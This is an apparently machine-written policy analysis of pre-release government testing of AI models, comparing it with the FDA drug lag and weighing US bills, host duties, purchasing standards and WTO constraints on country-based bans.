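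The FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, blamed the decline in new drug introductions on a shortage of scientific ideas, noting that introductions had also fallen in England, France and West Germany. Grabowski's *Drug Regulation and Innovation* examines both this explanation and regulation. According to its foreword, American introductions had dropped from a little under half of the worldwide rate to little more than a fifth. A worldwide shortage of ideas would not explain that drop, so regulation probably caused some of the decline, although Peltzman's figures alone can't show how much.

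The delays also led to deaths. Beta blockers, which reduce the risk to people who have had a heart attack, reached Europe in 1967 and the United States in 1976. Critics of the FDA estimated that the drugs would have saved at least 10,000 Americans a year. *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag* (Wardell, 1974) found that Britain suffered more harm than the United States from the side effects of new drugs but gained on balance, because it got useful drugs earlier and monitored them more closely once they were on sale. Grabowski explains that a regulator might still be too slow because officials who approve a dangerous drug face a heavy penalty, while the people who suffer from a delay are harder to identify and rarely blame the regulator. AI testers have the same incentive to delay, which is a good reason to set a time limit, such as 30 days, before testing begins.

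Britain's advantage lasted for decades. Between 1977 and 1987, it was first to introduce 114 new drugs and the United States 41, according to *The drug lag* (1989). The United States later moved ahead, at least of the EU. For cancer drugs that both approved between 2010 and 2019, the FDA took a median of 200 days and the European Medicines Agency's process took 426, according to *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials*. Congress had let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency had created faster procedures for important drugs, but Congress had not gone back to the rules of 1961. Staffing and procedures can therefore greatly change the length of a delay while the requirement to test stays in place.

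These studies measure when patients get a drug, not whether domestic companies fall behind. *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs* covers 17 drugs that both agencies approved. Eight came from European companies, eight from American companies and one from Japan, yet 88 per cent were authorised first in the United States. European companies used the faster American process too, so Europe's slower review made European patients wait but did not disadvantage European companies in particular. The early drug lag did harm American industry in one way, because companies could not export a drug that the FDA had not approved and so built factories abroad to supply countries that had approved it.

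A month's delay is short compared with the drug lag, but models also become outdated faster than drugs. Beta blockers were still useful after nine years. A 30-day review of a frontier model takes up about 60 per cent of the 49 days before its developer's next release. If the next release is also delayed by 30 days, though, the model is still the developer's best product for the full 49 days.

### AI products that reached Europe late

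Safety testing did not cause the best-known delays in bringing American AI products to Europe. Europeans have waited months for several of these products, and critics of regulation often cite the waits as a warning.

Google opened its Bard chatbot to American and British users in March 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information about how the company would protect users' privacy. In another case under privacy law, Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant in June 2024 when the same regulator objected to its plan to train models on Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta released a limited version in Europe in March 2025, about 18 months after the American launch.

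Apple launched its Apple Intelligence features in the United States in October 2024 but kept them off European iPhones for about five more months. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires the largest platforms to work with competitors' products, and said that complying might weaken its users' security. Also in 2024, Meta refused to offer the EU its first Llama models that could interpret images. That decision is harder to attribute to one law, because Meta complained only of an unpredictable regulatory environment.

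All of these delays began before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, so a legal duty to evaluate such models can't have caused them. The delays still show that large companies will launch late in a rich market when they are unsure what its law requires. If the EU's testing duties are vague, they could cause similar delays.

The European cases do not show that regulation holds back domestic developers in particular. The companies that launched late were American, and European users had to wait for their products. Mistral, the leading French developer, had to obey the same privacy law but was not at a disadvantage to Google or Meta in its own market.

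### What domestic developers might gain from review

The simplest answer to the competitive argument is that a rule about who may sell in a market applies to foreign sellers too, as in drug regulation and European privacy law. Grabowski suggests in a foreword that the American drug rules of 1962 slowed drug development worldwide, because foreign companies also wanted to sell in the United States. This answer doesn't fit the current American review of AI models, which is a voluntary arrangement with American developers and so puts no conditions on what a Chinese company can offer in the United States.

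Supporters of testing also argue that a short delay can prevent a longer interruption. Fable 5 was unavailable for more than two weeks because researchers found a way past its safeguards after its launch. If a 30-day review cut the chance of an 18-day shutdown from 20 per cent to 10 per cent, it would save 1.8 days on average but delay release by up to 30 days. The developer would lose more days on sale than it saved, even if the review overlapped with most of its own testing.

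The case for delay must rest on worse events than the loss of Fable 5. Astral Codex Ten argues that governments overreact after a catastrophe, and that even a small attack with an AI-assisted bioweapon could affect the AI industry as 11 September 2001 affected aviation. Modest rules that cost 1 per cent of training would probably be worthwhile if they halved the chance of a disaster in the near future. This is reasonable, but nobody has measured how much a review reduces that chance. A review before release would also have come too late to prevent some of the incidents of 2026, including the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents involved ran on models that OpenAI had not yet released.

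Safety rules may also protect American developers' lead. SB 53 makes large developers disclose how they secure their unreleased weights. Astral Codex Ten points out that the security needed to contain a dangerous model also helps to keep Chinese spies out. The theft of one flagship model's weights could erase most of a developer's lead in a day, a much bigger loss than any review under discussion would cause.

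A government test might also help a developer win customers, particularly banks and hospitals that have to justify their choice of supplier. There is little evidence of this so far, and Airbnb seems to have chosen Qwen for its speed and price. A test can reassure customers only if they learn the result, and the order's hacking tests are classified. A hospital can read CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which had no review before release, but it may never see what the government found when it reviewed an American model before release.

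### The dispute over the open-weight exemption

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defends the exemption for open-weight models in *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He argues that a closed developer controls the model, its safeguards and the servers it runs on, so officials can examine the product customers will use. Once a developer publishes weights, however, other people fine-tune them, compress them and connect them to tools. A federal test of the original could be out of date within days, while giving the model a misleading "government-approved glow".

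He also expects mandatory tests to favour the largest companies, which can absorb months of legal costs that smaller American developers can't. China would gain if American open models became slower and more expensive to release. He would prefer the government to test high-risk deployments instead, such as an agent with passwords and access to live networks, and to encourage open-weight developers to publish evaluations that others can repeat.

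Oktenli is right that a test of the original weights can't certify every later version. But a test before release can show what anyone will be able to do with the unmodified model, while the developer can still withhold the weights. Testing deployments, as he proposes, would protect a power company that runs an open model but would not cover a criminal who runs the same model on a rented server.

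His point about small developers would be stronger if the government made the review compulsory or lowered the threshold for coverage. The present framework is voluntary and reportedly covers only state-of-the-art models, which few small companies can train. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* raises a related concern that big developers could use required tests to hold back open-source competitors. The exemption removes that danger for as long as it lasts.

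Critics say review before release puts American developers of closed models at a disadvantage. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the framework could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost, which is probably not what they want". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution noted that the best open models are largely Chinese. He said the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

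The charge is correct that the burden falls on domestic developers, but removing the exemption would not change that, because Moonshot could decline to join a voluntary scheme. The burden is unequal because the United States has limited authority over a Chinese developer.

The exemption lets American developers of open-weight models publish as quickly as their Chinese competitors. Without it, they might lose up to a month in the part of the market where Chinese models are strongest and users are slowest to switch back. That is a fair commercial reason for the exemption, but the exemption also leaves the government without guaranteed access to these American models before release, after which nobody could recall them.

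An American company could also avoid review by publishing the weights of a model it had planned to keep closed. It would save at most a month and lose control over who sells access to the model, so few companies are likely to do this with their flagship models.

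## Ways to hold domestic and foreign models to one standard

A foreign developer such as Moonshot can decline to join a voluntary review, so a government that wants one standard for domestic and foreign models needs a rule that has some effect even when a developer refuses. The proposals in Washington follow five designs, and some combine two of them.

| Design | Who must get a model tested | When | Open-weight model whose developer refuses | Delay for domestic developers |
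|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory review above a threshold | The developer, in any country | Before release | The developer owes fines, but anyone can still download the model | The review period, less any overlap with the developer's own checks |
| Duty on hosts and large deployers | Companies that sell access to the model or use it on a large scale | Before they offer or adopt it | The host or the government tests the downloaded file, or hosts can't offer it | The same wait as for foreign models, if a developer's own API counts as a host |
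| NIST standards that bind through government purchasing | Suppliers to the government | Before a government sale | A supplier can have it tested; private users can ignore the rule | None for private sales |
| Fixed deadline, after which silence counts as consent | The developer | Before release, up to the deadline | The clock never starts, unless the law provides for this case | At most the deadline |
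| Rules aimed at named countries | Nobody, because origin decides | – | Agencies or hosts must avoid it, however safe it is | None |

### How the bills define a developer

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Senate in September 2025. It covers developers, meaning any "person" that designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, if training took more than 10²⁶ operations. This definition applies regardless of nationality. Deployment includes releasing an open-source system, so Moonshot couldn't avoid the law by giving a model away. A company like Anysphere would also count as a developer if it substantially modified a large enough Chinese model.

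Developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and supply what the programme needs, which may include code, training data and weights. Anyone who released a model without doing so would owe at least $1 million a day. At that rate, Z.ai would owe its entire 2025 revenue after 105 days, though the government might have no way to collect it.

The developer must take part in the tests but need not pass them. If the tests showed that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the department would give the developer a report, and nothing in the bill would stop the release. The bill sets no time limit for testing. A developer that had joined and handed over the material could arguably launch the same day. But the bill does not define taking part, so an energy secretary might claim that a developer has not taken part until the tests are finished.

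The compute threshold would probably exclude more Chinese models than any nationality rule in these bills. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. DeepSeek V3 used about 5.5 per cent of its parameters for each token. If K3 uses the same share, about 154 billion, and Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, twice as many as V3, the usual formula (6 × parameters used per token × training tokens) gives about 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold but less than a third of the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Moonshot may have used more, but a law meant to cover K3 shouldn't depend on that guess. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by resolution.

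The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte wrote with Democrat Lori Trahan, also starts at 10²⁶ operations and defines a developer without reference to nationality. Every developer above the threshold would have to publish a report on a new model no later than its release. Heavier duties depend on money spent and earned over the previous 36 months:

- A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
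- A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed organisation to assess its risk management continuously.

Z.ai would pass this revenue test, although its revenue is far below California's threshold. If its revenue doubled each year to reach $105 million in 2025, it totaled about $184 million over three years. Z.ai would count as large if it had also spent $1 billion on AI and trained a model above the compute threshold. Spending is a better measure than revenue for a company that gives its models away, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

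### Proposals to let the government block a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The suspension order would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acted in concert with the developer, and it would cover fine-tuned versions unless it said otherwise. An American host that had only downloaded Moonshot's K3 could argue that it was acting alone. A large host that had signed the agreement K3's licence requires would find that harder to argue.

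Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a similar power in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and that a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. The senators disagreed over who should run the tests. They had not published the text, so nobody outside the talks could check whether the draft covered foreign developers.

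OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules on 9 September. The proposals listed in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) include common testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reports and alignment tests that a developer would have to complete before deployment. OpenAI wants the rules to depend on a model's capability and to apply to its competitors as well as itself. Required testing before deployment could stop OpenAI from launching a model, but it would not have much effect on Moonshot unless the rules also applied to American companies that host its models.

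Anthropic goes further on open weights, supporting "requiring safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed", as quoted in *Regulate, Don't Ban*. In October, it was privately showing lawmakers a draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would require developers to test their models and let registered outside evaluators review them. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed an imminent risk of harm on about the scale in the FRONTIER Act, and no other agency could suspend one. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that clause, since Commerce shut off its models in June by letter, without going to a judge.

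The framework behind Anthropic's bill is narrower than the company's call to test all capable models. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the rules would cover only developers of very large models that have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A small Chinese company with an excellent open-weight model could fall below both thresholds.

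Critics suspect that American developers want rules that would burden cheaper competitors. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute accepts that many people at these companies sincerely worry about safety. But he thinks commercial motives matter too, because customers can switch to open-weight models. The size thresholds in Anthropic's bill weaken this suspicion because they would spare the smaller of those competitors, but they also mean the bill wouldn't create a single standard.

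### Where the bills stand

Congress has passed none of these proposals, and any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill was referred to committee on the day the senators introduced it, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists nothing since. The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. On 19 November, two Democrats and a Republican in the House published an outline of another bill, announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

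Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. With 56 Senate seats, they will need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most legislation requires, and President Trump can veto what they pass. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* counts the FRONTIER Act among the proposals that the 60-vote rule favours, because it has had bipartisan support. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has objected to anything that might hinder the industry.

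### Putting the duty on hosts and large deployers

Hosts are the easiest companies to reach when a foreign developer refuses to cooperate, but none of the bills above mainly targets them. A law could allow a cloud company to offer a model only if a recognised tester had examined that exact file, which the company would identify by its hash. The tester could download K3 without Moonshot's consent. A large deployer such as Airbnb would have the same duty before letting customers use a model.

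Hosts currently leave this work to their customers. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says that Microsoft is the only major cloud provider that has publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it makes customers responsible for assessing the risk. Many of them know far less about testing than Microsoft does.

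If testing took 22 days, as it did for GLM-5.2, American hosts would start selling a Chinese model about three weeks after its release. Unless the law also treated American developers' own APIs as hosts, OpenAI could launch a closed model on its own service without waiting for a test. Even if the law covered those APIs, OpenAI could have the test done during its final checks and launch with little delay, whereas testers usually see a Chinese model only once it is public. Z.ai could shorten its wait by giving testers early access, so foreign developers would have a commercial reason to cooperate.

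A testing requirement for model hosts would have to deal with the thousands of modified versions that people publish. Nobody can test them all, but a small amount of training can remove a model's refusals. A workable law might require a new test when a modification weakens the safeguards or clearly improves a dangerous skill, and otherwise let hosts rely on the original test.

The duty would also not cover anyone who runs a model privately. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device. He wants the US government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority. This might draw ordinary users away from Chinese models, though probably not criminals.

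### Standards that bind through government purchasing

NIST can publish testing standards without a new law, but it cannot make anyone follow them. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes that they take the same route as SP 800-171, NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information held by contractors. That guidance later became a condition of defence contracts. The article predicts that cloud companies would adopt a standard for AI models first, because large customers and auditors would ask for it, and that federal buyers would adopt it afterwards.

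The precedent is encouraging about how widely a standard can apply, but less so about how quickly. NIST published SP 800-171 in 2015, and the Defense Department gave contractors until the end of 2017 to comply. For years afterwards, the department relied mostly on contractors' own assurances that they had complied, and it began phasing in a certification programme only in November 2025. If an AI standard took as long to go through the same stages, many generations of models would be released before certification began.

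Purchasing rules don't delay private sales, so they avoid most of the objection that review hurts competitiveness. They also treat foreign and domestic models alike if the standard does. A contractor building on Qwen could pay for the tests even if Alibaba refused to help, although it couldn't supply records of how Alibaba had trained the model. But a business with no government customers could ignore the standard. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants to close that gap. She has proposed enforceable safety standards written by NIST, with independent audits before release, according to the National Law Review.

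### A deadline after which silence counts as consent

American merger law shows how a fixed deadline can work. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days. If the government does nothing in that time, they may go ahead. If it has concerns, it can ask for more information, and the companies must then answer and wait a further period before merging. Foreign companies must file too if the deal has a large enough connection to the United States.

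A similar law for AI would give developers more certainty than the August framework, because officials could extend the wait only by a formal step with its own limits. It would also put pressure on the testers, and if CAISI had too few staff to finish in 30 days, a dangerous model could go on sale untested. The deadline therefore makes sense only if testing has enough funding or the most capable models need an explicit decision before they can be sold.

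If a developer never files, the waiting period never starts. Congress could start it for hosts on the day the weights become public. People could then have downloaded K3 for themselves on 27 July without waiting, but American cloud companies could not have offered it until 26 August unless the government cleared it earlier. The wait of up to 30 days would come before launch for a closed American model and after launch for a Chinese open-weight model, so both would reach the customers of American hosts with a similar delay.

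Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Dario Amodei's outline of 30 November includes a different waiting period, a possible 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to build its successor. This would slow progress itself, whereas a release deadline mainly delays sales. It would also be much harder to apply abroad. An American regulator can act when a Chinese model reaches American customers, but it has no comparable power over what Moonshot's researchers do with a model in Beijing. Unless China adopted the same rule, it would slow only American developers.

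### Rules aimed at named countries

A rule that bans models by their developer's country requires no testing. The government only needs to know who developed a model, so the rule costs little to apply, takes effect immediately and doesn't delay domestic developers. But it sets no safety standard. It would ban a Chinese model that resisted every attack and allow an open-weight model with the same weaknesses as DeepSeek-R1 if its developer were in the United States or any other country not on the list.

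The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, is a mild version of this approach. According to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, the bill would promote the use of "qualified" open models and require regular public announcements about the risks of models from foreign adversaries. As described there, it would not test or ban any models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) shows that the bill had moved forward in Congress by 6 September, but Congress has not enacted it.

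### What trade law allows

China, the United States and the EU all belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its national treatment rule requires members to treat imports no less favourably than similar domestic products, and its most-favoured-nation rule requires them to treat one member's products no worse than another's. A law that barred Chinese models but admitted equally capable American and French ones would conflict with both rules unless an exception applied.

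It is unclear which WTO agreement covers an AI model. Access through an API looks like a service, and a model built into a robot is part of a good, but governments have never agreed how to classify a downloaded file. The classification matters because the agreement on services requires national treatment only in sectors a country has chosen to open. The United States made broad commitments on computer services in the 1990s, before companies sold access to language models.

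For goods, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade adds that a technical rule must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, such as national security or human safety. It also requires officials to test foreign products as quickly as they can and treat them no worse than domestic ones in the queue. If the agreement applied to AI models, CAISI could not finish testing American models in 30 days and leave Chinese ones waiting for six months.

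A rule based on capability is much easier to defend. Suppose a law bars any model that gives detailed help with biological weapons when asked. More Chinese models than American ones might fail, but they would fail because of the danger the law is meant to prevent.

A neutrally worded rule can still treat foreign products worse than domestic ones. In 2009, the United States banned flavoured cigarettes but exempted menthol. The law named no country, but the clove cigarettes it banned came mostly from Indonesia, while most menthol cigarettes on the American market were American. Indonesia complained and won in 2012, because menthol also makes smoking easier to start and the United States could not justify the different treatment. An AI test that marked models down for repeating the Chinese government's claims, but not those of any other government, would be open to the same complaint.

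A country rule would usually have to rely on the WTO's security exception, which lets a member take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that each country can judge for itself whether the exception applies. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel rejected that view and held that panels may check whether an emergency exists. In 2022, other panels ruled against US tariffs on steel and a US requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as made in China.

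Those defeats had little practical effect. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had no judges since 2020 because Washington blocked new appointments, so the rulings never became binding. China could therefore win a case against an American ban on its models and still be unable to enforce the result. The EU is more exposed because it and China have both joined an interim arrangement for hearing appeals, so a European ban based only on origin could lead to a binding ruling.

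These rules largely do not cover government purchasing. The main agreement on goods exempts what a government buys for its own use, and China has not joined the separate agreement that opens public contracts to foreign suppliers. The order removing DeepSeek from federal systems is therefore easier to defend under trade law than a ban on private hosts would be.

### The charge of double standards

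Global Times accuses the Open-Source AI Leadership Act of "blatant double standards" because it promotes American open models and publicises the risks of foreign models only. The newspaper argues that Washington is turning open-source software into a geopolitical weapon, and that China welcomes cooperation and opposes administrative barriers. Evans says his bill addresses "growing national security and economic risks" from models developed by foreign adversaries.

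*Test, Standardize, Restrict* gives a fuller American answer, arguing that Chinese models have so far faced less scrutiny than American ones. It says that American developers test their models thoroughly and publish the results while Chinese developers do neither, and that until 2026 UK AISI had published evaluations only of American systems. On this view, public warnings about Chinese models supply information that American companies already provide about their own. The claim about Chinese developers is too sweeping, since Z.ai published benchmark scores for GLM-5.2 that CAISI reproduced, and it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 to test the safeguards.

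The other American reply is that China already screens foreign models. *Regulate, Don't Ban* points out that a developer from any country must satisfy China's internet regulator before offering a model to the Chinese public. This undermines the newspaper's claim that China opposes administrative barriers and makes a Chinese complaint about pre-release testing in general hard to take seriously. But China applies the same requirement to Chinese companies and mainly checks political content. The requirement therefore doesn't justify an American rule that provides for public warnings about one country's models but not about similar flaws in others.

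Congress could answer much of the criticism by requiring the same tests and public warnings for American open models. *Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes eventually handing the testing to a neutral international agency whose results all governments would accept, and suggests inviting China to help design it. Its findings would be harder for China to dismiss than CAISI's, but the agency would need access to secret test questions and unreleased models that the American and Chinese governments have not yet been willing to show each other.
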